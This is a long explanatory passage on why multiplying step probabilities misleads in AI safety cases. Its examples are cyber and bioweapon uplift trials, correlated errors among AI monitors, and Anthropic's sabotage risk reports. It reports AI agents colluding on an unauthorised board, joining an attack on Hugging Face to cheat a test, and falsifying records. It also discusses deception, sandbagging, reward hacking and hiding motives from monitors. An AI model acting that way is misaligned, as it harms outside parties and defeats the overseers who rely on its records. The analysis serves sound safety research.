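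The published averages fit this simple model poorly. To average 16 steps, Opus 4.6 would need to pass each one about 95.3% of the time, and it would then finish the whole attack in about 22% of runs. It finished in none of its ten runs, which would happen only about 9% of the time at that rate. If Mythos Preview passed each step 96.3% of the time in April, its seven unsuccessful runs should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they lasted nearly 18.

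Both results could be due to chance, but one would expect them if a few hard steps late in the attack stopped most runs. In the extreme case, a model always passes 31 of the 32 steps and passes the remaining one 30% of the time, so it finishes 30% of its runs. Doubling its success rate on that step would double the rate for the whole attack, and no other improvement would raise it.

AISI's second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, is a clearer example. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network that used ordinary office technology and could not complete the attack. The newer version completed it in three of ten runs. A developer could have soundly argued in April that this attack was very unlikely because the model could not get past one necessary part, but that argument would have been out of date by May. AISI says that notable improvements do not always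 require a new model release, so a safety case updated only at each release could miss them.

Success rates on single tasks can also mislead about a whole chain. On AISI's separate expert-level tasks, the April version succeeded 73% of the time. Multiplying that rate across 32 steps gives about a one in 24,000 chance of success, but the same model completed the 32-step attack in three of ten runs. Most of the 32 steps are presumably easier than an expert-level task, so 73% is too low to use as the success rate for each step.

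A model can also retry failed steps within a run. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. The model's probability of passing a step therefore depends partly on how much computing the attacker will pay for. Attackers can also repeat whole runs. If each run has a 30% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

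Ten runs are too few to measure these rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The improvement between April and May could therefore be smaller or larger than it looks, although the newer version's success in the second simulation is further evidence that it was real.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. The models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the earlier four-step calculation, this corresponds to unlimited tries with no risk of arrest. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans tests with active defenders. Those results should be more informative about the probability of a real attack, because they will show how much a failed step sets an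 attacker back.

Any estimate based on such tests needs a date. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the physical work is harder to test, and researchers use harmless substitutes. Several earlier trials tested planning on paper. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes some in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots.) Participants who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards wrote much better plans, with fewer critical errors, than those who had only the internet.

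Better plans don't necessarily lead to better laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, and found no evidence that Claude helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, so the trial was a weak test of how much novices need help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on a series of tasks with harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

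| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Grew the cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembled the DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Produced the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Product of the three rates | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Completed all three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. In both groups, this was well above the product of the separate success rates. Part of the gap arises because nobody could start producing the virus before succeeding with the cells, so the product counts the cell task twice. Multiplying only the rates for DNA and virus gives 2.8% with AI and 2.2% without, or about four people in total, compared with the nine who finished.

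Selection probably explains much of the remaining difference. Of the 23 people who produced the virus, nine (39%) had also assembled the DNA, compared with 17% of all participants. Some of this gap comes from the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, few of whom completed any of the core tasks. Persistence would also affect success at multiple steps in a real attack. Only nine people completed both tasks, which is too few to measure the strength of the dependence precisely.

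When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed a moderate correlation between success with the cells and success with the virus, and expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Without the correlation, their assumed rates would have given 13% and 31%. Both sets of figures were far too high because the tasks proved much harder than expected. For instance, they assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did. In a companion study, experts and forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%.

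The trial found no significant difference between the groups on the main measure. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

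After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all five of the trial's tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. The combined estimate suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Some of them might have finished the tasks with more time.

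Hong and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences in skill between people, estimates that success on the whole sequence is about 1.3 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying this per-task effect over the three core tasks would instead make success 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely, and using the ends of the per-task interval would give anything from 0.4 to 18 times.

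Multiplying AI's effects on each step can overstate its overall effect, because AI may help people through an early step who then fail at a later one. Suppose 20 of 100 people can pass the first step without AI, and ten of those 20 can pass the second. AI triples the number who pass the first step to 60, but it doesn't help anyone with the second, and the extra 40 people can't do it. Multiplying the two effects would give three times as many people finishing, but the same ten people finish with or without AI. If AI instead helped with the step that stops most people, the overall effect could be as large as the effect on that step.

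For a safety argument, the result for the whole sequence is more relevant than the average for separate tasks, but it is less precise because so few people finished. An author can reasonably report both. It would be misleading to cite the lack of a significant difference as proof that AI gives no help, or to multiply the average effect as though it applied equally to everyone at every step.

Even the whole sequence was only part of a pathway. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the results of the tasks into one project. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with experience. The AI models also dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced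 AI, and their results are even weaker evidence about the stronger models released since.

### Estimates for whole pathways

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of misuse from beginning to end. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, sets out nine models of different computer attacks. Each divides an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

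SaferAI's researchers linked these quantities to AI models' scores on two tests of hacking ability. Human experts and AI systems playing experts estimated how a given score would affect each quantity. The researchers combined the estimates by simulation, which gives a range of results instead of a single figure. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, though the main reason differed between the nine models.

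Including the number of attackers and attempts is clearly better than making a claim about a single attempt. The approach also captures one kind of dependence, because a better AI model raises several estimates at once. Other shared factors, such as the attackers' skill or the weakness of the target, don't show up in an AI model's test score, so analysts have to add them to the simulation. Each run must then use the same value for a shared factor at every step, as with the two valves of the same uncertain model.

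For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with a strong record of accurate forecasts about the final outcome instead of the steps. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

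A constant risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 3% over ten years, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. These figures are meant to cover every pathway, every attempt and any dependence between steps, so nobody has to multiply the probabilities of individual steps. But a reader can't tell which pathways the experts had in mind or how they allowed for dependence. Two experts could both answer 1.5% for incompatible reasons, and a developer couldn't tell from that number which step to make harder.

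Most of the experts had expected AI to reach the level in the question after 2030, but a test by the institute and the research group SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. This doesn't show that the 1.5% estimate was wrong, because it was conditional on AI reaching that level, whenever that happened. But experts who imagined it happening in the early 2030s may also have assumed other changes by then, such as cheaper laboratory equipment.

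Hong and colleagues' trial offers a partial check on the experts' forecast, because participants in the AI group could use o3. For the whole sequence of core tasks, the upper end of the trial's confidence interval is 2.6 times, well below the fivefold increase in the forecast. The two figures measure different things, since AI could also raise the risk by helping people plan an attack, encouraging more of them to try, or assisting those who already have laboratory skills. But the comparison suggests that the virology test was a poor sign of how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, so a forecast that depends on AI passing it may have overstated the risk from 2025 models.

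## Shared causes among AI models and their safeguards

In the AI example, an attack can happen only if the safeguards fail (condition B). Developers use several safeguards at once, so B is a combination of failures. They train the model to behave well and to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are often smaller AI models, scan the user's messages and the model's answers, and can block either. Other models monitor records of use, and people review the cases that look worst. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes similar layers, from written policy and training to live enforcement. Anthropic also lists access controls, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and threat intelligence among its protections against misuse.

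Engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that extra layers add no protection if they always fail in the same cases as the first.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Because many of the layers are AI models, it matters how often different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other is Stanford University's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

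| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random | Increase if the models share a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 7 points |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 2 points |

Having the same developer explains only a small part of the agreement between models. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

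Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some questions are also harder for every model, and Eckhardt and Lee gave a similar explanation for why separate programmers fail on the same inputs. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. Even if each model had got 70% of the questions wrong, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all 37 missing at least one question in common if their errors were independent.

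Kim and colleagues' percentages do not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the rate on Helm, they give the same wrong answer on 7.2% of questions. Someone who compares their answers to catch mistakes would then miss more than five times as many as if the errors were independent.

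Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both effects in one measure, which they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more often than this, and 1 means that they always agree. The two models in the example agree on 79.2% of questions, and their chance agreement is 65.3%, so their CAPA is 0.40.

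Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity as measured by CAPA. More accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

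Both teams found that better models' mistakes are more alike. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agrees with others on wrong answers about five points more often. If the trend continues, checking one model with another will become less useful as the models become harder for people to check. But faulty questions may explain part of the trend. In seven cases in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. As a model makes fewer real errors, such questions make up a larger share of its apparent ones.

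A follow-up, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), found large differences between pairs of models. Each model answered every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, five times. The researchers compared every answer from one model with every answer from another, leaving out comparisons in which both were right. Across four pairs, the share of the remaining comparisons in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Four pairs are too few to show what is typical, but they show that a developer can't assume one figure for all pairs.

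### A second model as a checker

Suppose an AI model writes code in 10,000 places where it could introduce a serious flaw. In 9,500 of them the flaw would be ordinary, and the model introduces it 2% of the time. In the other 500 it would be subtle, and the model introduces it 60% of the time. The model therefore introduces 190 ordinary flaws and 300 subtle ones, 490 in all.

A second model checks the code. It misses 2% of ordinary flaws and 60% of subtle ones. If engineers test it on planted flaws, 95% of them ordinary and 5% subtle, it misses 4.9%. The first model leaves 490 flaws, so multiplying by 4.9% predicts that 24 will get past the checker. But 300 of the 490 are subtle, and the checker misses 180 of those and about four of the ordinary ones. In total, about 184 get through, nearly eight times as many as predicted.

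| Checker | Misses in the test on planted flaws | Flaws that get through, out of 490 |
|---|---|---|
| A second model, if its misses were independent | 4.9% | 24 |
| A second model that finds the same flaws hard | 4.9% | 184 |
| A copy that makes exactly the same mistakes | 4.9% | 490 |
| A simple program that misses 15% of flaws of either kind | 15% | 74 |
| The second model and the simple program together | – | 28 |

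The simple program misses three times as many flaws in the test as the second model, yet it lets through fewer than half as many of the first model's flaws. A developer who chose the checker by test score would pick the worse one. The figures also depend on the first model's flaws being accidental. If that model left flaws on purpose and made all 490 subtle, the second model would miss 294.

Adding human reviewers at the end of the process may not help. If they read only the code the checker flags, they can correct its false alarms but won't see the 184 flaws it missed.

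Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models and to review changes to its code, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The exam results suggest that using a different company's model as the monitor would remove only a small part of the dependence, but exam questions are a rough guide to monitoring. To estimate the dependence in monitoring, a developer would have to test the monitor on mistakes that the monitored model makes.

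### Training techniques with the same weaknesses

The same problem can arise between the techniques that developers use to train a model to be safe. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail. The table gives their judgement for five of the techniques:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
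|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | no |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | may fail | may fail | may fail | no | may fail |
| AI systems collude | no | may fail | may fail | may fail | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task spoils behaviour generally | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | no |
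| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | no |
| The model applies its safety training wrongly in new situations | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

With human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. With AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers. All three fit easily into companies' existing training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who uses all three has much less protection than three independent layers would give.

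In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Dung and Mai think the techniques would complement each other well because only the last condition in the table threatens both. But they know of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art model, so nobody can rely on the combination yet.

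The other two techniques are iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Both seem less exposed to the shared weaknesses, but both would be expensive or greatly reduce performance. Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text on some entries for these two, including whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion.

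They therefore conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The simple program in the code example is a technique of the first kind. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case the usual ones stop working.

Dung and Mai's entries are judgements from theory, and they call the analysis exploratory. A shared weakness doesn't give a joint probability. Calculating one would require knowing how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under that condition. For example, if the model never learns to feign good behaviour, it doesn't matter that four of the five techniques might fail to stop it. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which they consider promising additions because these controls work so differently.

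### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills on tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

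The figure of 1,200 includes agents that were not on the board during the attack. Of the 533 that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group cheat and were inclined to help their "peers".

A high rate of joining doesn't by itself prove dependence, since 533 independent agents with a 90% chance each would give the same result. The dependence comes from prior uncertainty about the model that all the agents share. Suppose an analyst had thought there was a 1% chance that this kind of model would join such an attack 90% of the time, and a 99% chance that it never would. Each agent then has a 0.9% chance of joining. If the agents were independent, the chance that ten particular agents all join would be less than one in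 a hundred billion billion. The correct figure is 1% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35%. Copies of one AI model resemble the two valves of the same uncertain design, because finding that one is bad makes the others much more likely to be bad.

The agents were also in contact, and a few of them coordinated the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR's counts therefore can't show how many agents would have attacked alone. As a preventive measure, keeping agents apart removes the influence of messages but not any tendencies they share. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, so their absence from the attack is no evidence that they would have refused to take part.

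The agents also falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR studied. The falsified entries METR noticed were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at human investigators. Still, a monitor depends on accurate records, so it may be more likely to fail when an agent is misbehaving. A safety argument that multiplies the probability of misbehaviour by the monitor's ordinary miss rate ignores this possible increase.

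### Eleven months without a classifier

An organisation can also lose several layers to an ordinary mistake. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to figures from Anthropic's August 2026 report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

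A single internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the later review that might have caught what the classifiers missed. Vetting for the same traffic was also weak. It was done by outside vendors, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many of them could not have screened out attackers, even less capable ones.

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of dangerous requests when they are running, and 2% of dangerous requests arrive by a route where neither runs. Each layer then misses about 3% overall. Multiplying 3% by 3% gives 0.09%, but both layers actually miss 2.01% of dangerous requests, more than 20 times that figure. Almost all of these misses come from the uncovered route, just as the shared term dominates in the beta-factor model. Even perfect classifiers would only reduce the rate to 2%. Testing a classifier where it runs, however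 thoroughly, gives no information about such a route.

The loss of logging also made the gap harder to notice. As with double contingency, the delay matters because a second failure has about 48 times as long to occur during an eleven-month gap as during a one-week gap.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent on the platforms in this period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

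Reading flagged transcripts mainly catches false alarms. To find out how much Sonnet 5 missed, staff would need to read a large random sample of unflagged exchanges. Finding nothing dangerous in 3,000 of them would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.1% were dangerous, which could still be 133,000 exchanges.

A different failure affected the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work. The improper access had been possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the blocking biological classifiers, so access control and the classifiers had again failed in the same place.

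Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about, and it corrected the risk rating it had published in February. One such gap is weak evidence about how common they are, but much stronger evidence that a safety argument should cover which safeguards run on each route into a model and what could turn off several of them at once.

### Making the layers more separate

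Defence in depth still has value despite these shared causes. In the code example, a checker that shares most of the first model's blind spots still catches 306 of 490 flaws. Developers can also reduce the dependence between layers, and some evidence suggests that this works.

One way to reduce shared failures is to choose models by how differently they err. The pairs in the GPQA-Diamond study differed by a factor of more than 20, so measuring several candidates could help much more than just buying from another company. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit in weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor. But they measured gains in ability, and two models that err differently on science questions may still overlook the same dangerous request.

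Giving the checker a different job may help even when the models are related. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records of the July incident, although copies of the same model were among the agents in the test. The searching copies reported 96 transcripts with falsified entries but missed several cases, mostly because the falsification was complex, according to METR. These copies were not members of the group and had no test score to protect. This suggests that related models can expose one another's misconduct when they have separate tasks and no contact, but one investigation can't show how reliably they do so.

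Separate records and separate people helped Anthropic. The raw transcripts survived the loss of logging, so the company could search them afterwards. The outside tip came from someone who didn't depend on Anthropic's monitoring, and the company contained the improper access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Both protections took effect too late to prevent the failure, but they limited the damage.

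A developer could find gaps in coverage sooner by regularly sending a harmless test request through every route into a model and checking that it is blocked and logged. Monthly tests on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the missing classifiers within weeks. But the tests only cover routes that someone has listed, and Anthropic admits that its February report did not consider those platforms as a source of risk.

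Testers can estimate the joint failure rate directly by running the same hostile requests against all the layers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests get past the model's own refusals, and the classifier misses 100 of those 500. That is a 20% miss rate on the requests that get past the model, even if the classifier misses only 2% of all 10,000. Multiplying the separate rates of 5% and 2% gives an estimate of 10 requests getting past both layers, but 100 do.

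## Combined-condition claims in AI developers' risk reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on whether its AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. It rates each risk in words such as "very low", and often justifies the rating by arguing that several unlikely conditions would all have to be true. Most of these conditions concern the model itself, such as whether it has dangerous goals and whether it could hide them. When Anthropic released the first report, it said it knew of no similar document from any other leading developer.

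### A motive that never shows

Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not completely negligible". It argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic didn't think these claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine pathways to catastrophe one at a time.

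The claim about hidden reasoning rested partly on tests. In one of them, the model had to do an ordinary task and secretly complete a harmful one alongside it. Opus 4 did poorly, and when it wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task. A deceptive model might fail such a test on purpose, but Anthropic replied that two things would then have to be true:

- Opus 4 recognised the tests without writing down any reasoning about them, and chose to think aloud.
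- It gave almost no sign of its deceptive motive in any other setting where people or software monitored it.

Anthropic called the second condition "very unlikely", partly because the model would have to work out, without any written reasoning, how to hide its motive.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected that a model might keep quiet about its goals without having to devise a plan to do so, either because silence came naturally or because training had taught it. This is more likely if training discourages a model from writing down harmful reasoning, which Anthropic's training had done to a limited extent. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible, then looked again when METR asked for details and found that it might not have been.

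METR thought training could also have taught the model to recognise tests without any written reasoning. It was particularly concerned about reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating. Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, which may have taught Opus 4 to cheat when it could and avoid revealing it. The same training could therefore produce a bad motive, an ability to recognise tests without writing about them, and a lack of warning signs everywhere else.

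Suppose a model with a deceptive motive has a 30% chance of revealing it in each monitored setting. If 20 such settings are independent, the chance that the motive stays hidden in all of them is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. But if there is also a 5% chance that training has taught the model never to put such motives into words, the chance that the motive stays hidden rises to about 5%, and monitoring another hundred settings would barely lower it.

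METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. The objection only slightly reduced METR's confidence, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Those limited abilities are therefore the most important part of the case, but the report did not rank its evidence this way. METR asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

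Anyone drawing conclusions from a model's silence needs to know whether its developer trained it to be silent. This also applies to other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR had evaluated using a similar checklist.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the company makes three claims about dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently across situations:

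- Models trained by its current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have such goals.
- Its tests found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from those tests.

Anthropic says that none of these is sufficient, but that together they make the chance of such goals very low. The claims fit together through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence:

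P(goals given no evidence) = P(goals) × P(no evidence given goals) ÷ P(no evidence)

Here P(goals) comes from the claim about training methods, and P(no evidence given goals) comes from the claim about hiding. The calculation assumes that a safe model never sets off a false alarm and that a dangerous one passes only if it can hide its goals. It uses the earlier ranges of 15% to 45% for "unlikely" and 1% to 15% for "very unlikely". With 15% for the goals and 1% for hiding them, the probability of dangerous goals given no evidence is about 0.2%. With 45% and 15%, it is about 11%. Some readers would call 0.2% very low, but few would say that of 11%.

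The claims would also all be weaker if dangerous models can hide their goals. Anthropic bases its view of its training methods partly on earlier models, which showed no warning signs in wide use, but those models may have been hiding their goals too. Both their record and the tests of Opus 4.6 would then be much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid discovery, but considers this very unlikely for models at or below the level of early 2026.

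Anthropic also used a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, to check that its training tasks did not reward the pursuit of power. Opus 4.5 read the code for each task and scored it from 0 (no concern) to 100. No task scored above 18. This check is useful for finding obvious problems, but Opus 4.5 would also have given a low score to a task with a dangerous incentive that it failed to recognise.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with the evidence

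Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the whole company and rates four threats:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

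On its policy page, Anthropic describes its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but these overall ratings contain no numbers.

It is also hard to tell what some of the ratings measure. Anthropic is mainly concerned with sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half or more. Suppose sabotage would raise that chance from 2% to 3%. If the probability of sabotage is 1%, it adds one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either the 1% chance of sabotage or the one-in-10,000 increase in the chance of catastrophe.

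METR reviewed the argument about automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it also cited evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6.

A rating can be correct even if the evidence offered for it isn't good enough. Someone who glances at the sky and predicts that a bridge will survive the winter may be right, but an engineer still shouldn't approve the bridge on that basis. The same applies to a safety case, because the developer will probably reuse the argument for its next model. If the argument was weak and the rating was right for other reasons, the next rating could easily be wrong.

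METR also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use its models, and offer them finer answer options. Coarse options, like vague words, hide differences between estimates. If the lowest option is "below 50%", someone who thinks the chance is 1% gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is 49%, and even if everyone chose that option, the survey couldn't support a more precise claim than "below 50%".

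Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. METR's other objection was that this argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially before that point, which could also contribute to the danger.

### Attempt and success

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a more capable model in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It reasoned that for Claude Mythos Preview to cause harm, the model must attempt a harmful action and the action must succeed:

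P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

Anthropic estimates the risk of an attempt from what it knows about the model's behaviour, and the risk of success from its monitoring and security. It says the evidence for the two estimates is "often independent", but it uses its tests of covert abilities for both. If those tests miss an ability, the model may be more likely both to make an unpredicted attempt and to avoid being caught.

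Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is much better at concealment than the tests suggest. If so, it has a 20% chance of attempting harm, and an attempt succeeds half the time. Otherwise, it has a 1% chance of attempting harm, and an attempt succeeds 2% of the time. Averaged over both cases, the probability of an attempt is about 2% and the probability of success is 4.4%. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.09%, but the true probability of harm is about 0.5%, roughly six times as high.

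Anthropic makes a more explicit joint-probability claim about misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations. The main danger is that one of these situations might also give the model a good opportunity to do damage, a combination Anthropic expects to be "rare, but possible".

"Rare" could mean rare in a single conversation or rare in a year. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 triggers the misbehaviour, one in 100,000 offers a good opportunity, and the two are independent. Over 100 million conversations a year, the chance that they coincide at least once is 1%. But if a good opportunity makes the misbehaviour 100 times more likely, the chance is 63%. In his review of Anthropic's August report, Thezvi suggests that having a lot to gain might itself trigger a model's misbehaviour.

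Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but the model was also more capable and worked more autonomously. Without numbers, readers can't tell how such changes combine. If a model became half as likely to attempt harm but three times as likely to succeed when it tried, the risk would rise by half. The phrase "higher than for previous models" is useful because a reader who saw only "very low" in both February and April would have thought nothing had changed.

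Anthropic also changed its description of the threat, though less visibly. In February, it said serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. In April, it said only that the impact would be "higher". By then, Mythos Preview was already working extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card (the published report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for its newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had called the alignment risk "low", while the main text called it "very low". Few readers could have told from the evidence which one Anthropic meant, because the same arguments could support either.

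### Three kinds of misalignment, with three factors each

Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out the argument more formally. Misalignment here means reasoning inside a model that a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for the model, and that could affect what it does. The report divides the risk as follows:

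```
Total risk = risk from the eight listed pathways
           + risk from pathways not on the list
           + risk from misalignment that someone engineered

Risk from the eight listed pathways
           = known misalignment
           + unknown pervasive misalignment
           + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each of these three kinds
           = probability that it occurs
           × expected harm if it occurs
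           × share of the harm left after mitigation
```

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment appears in such a wide range of situations that testing should reveal it, while the context-dependent kind appears in so few that testing could miss it. The ratings are all in words:

| Kind | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Mitigation |
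|---|---|---|---|
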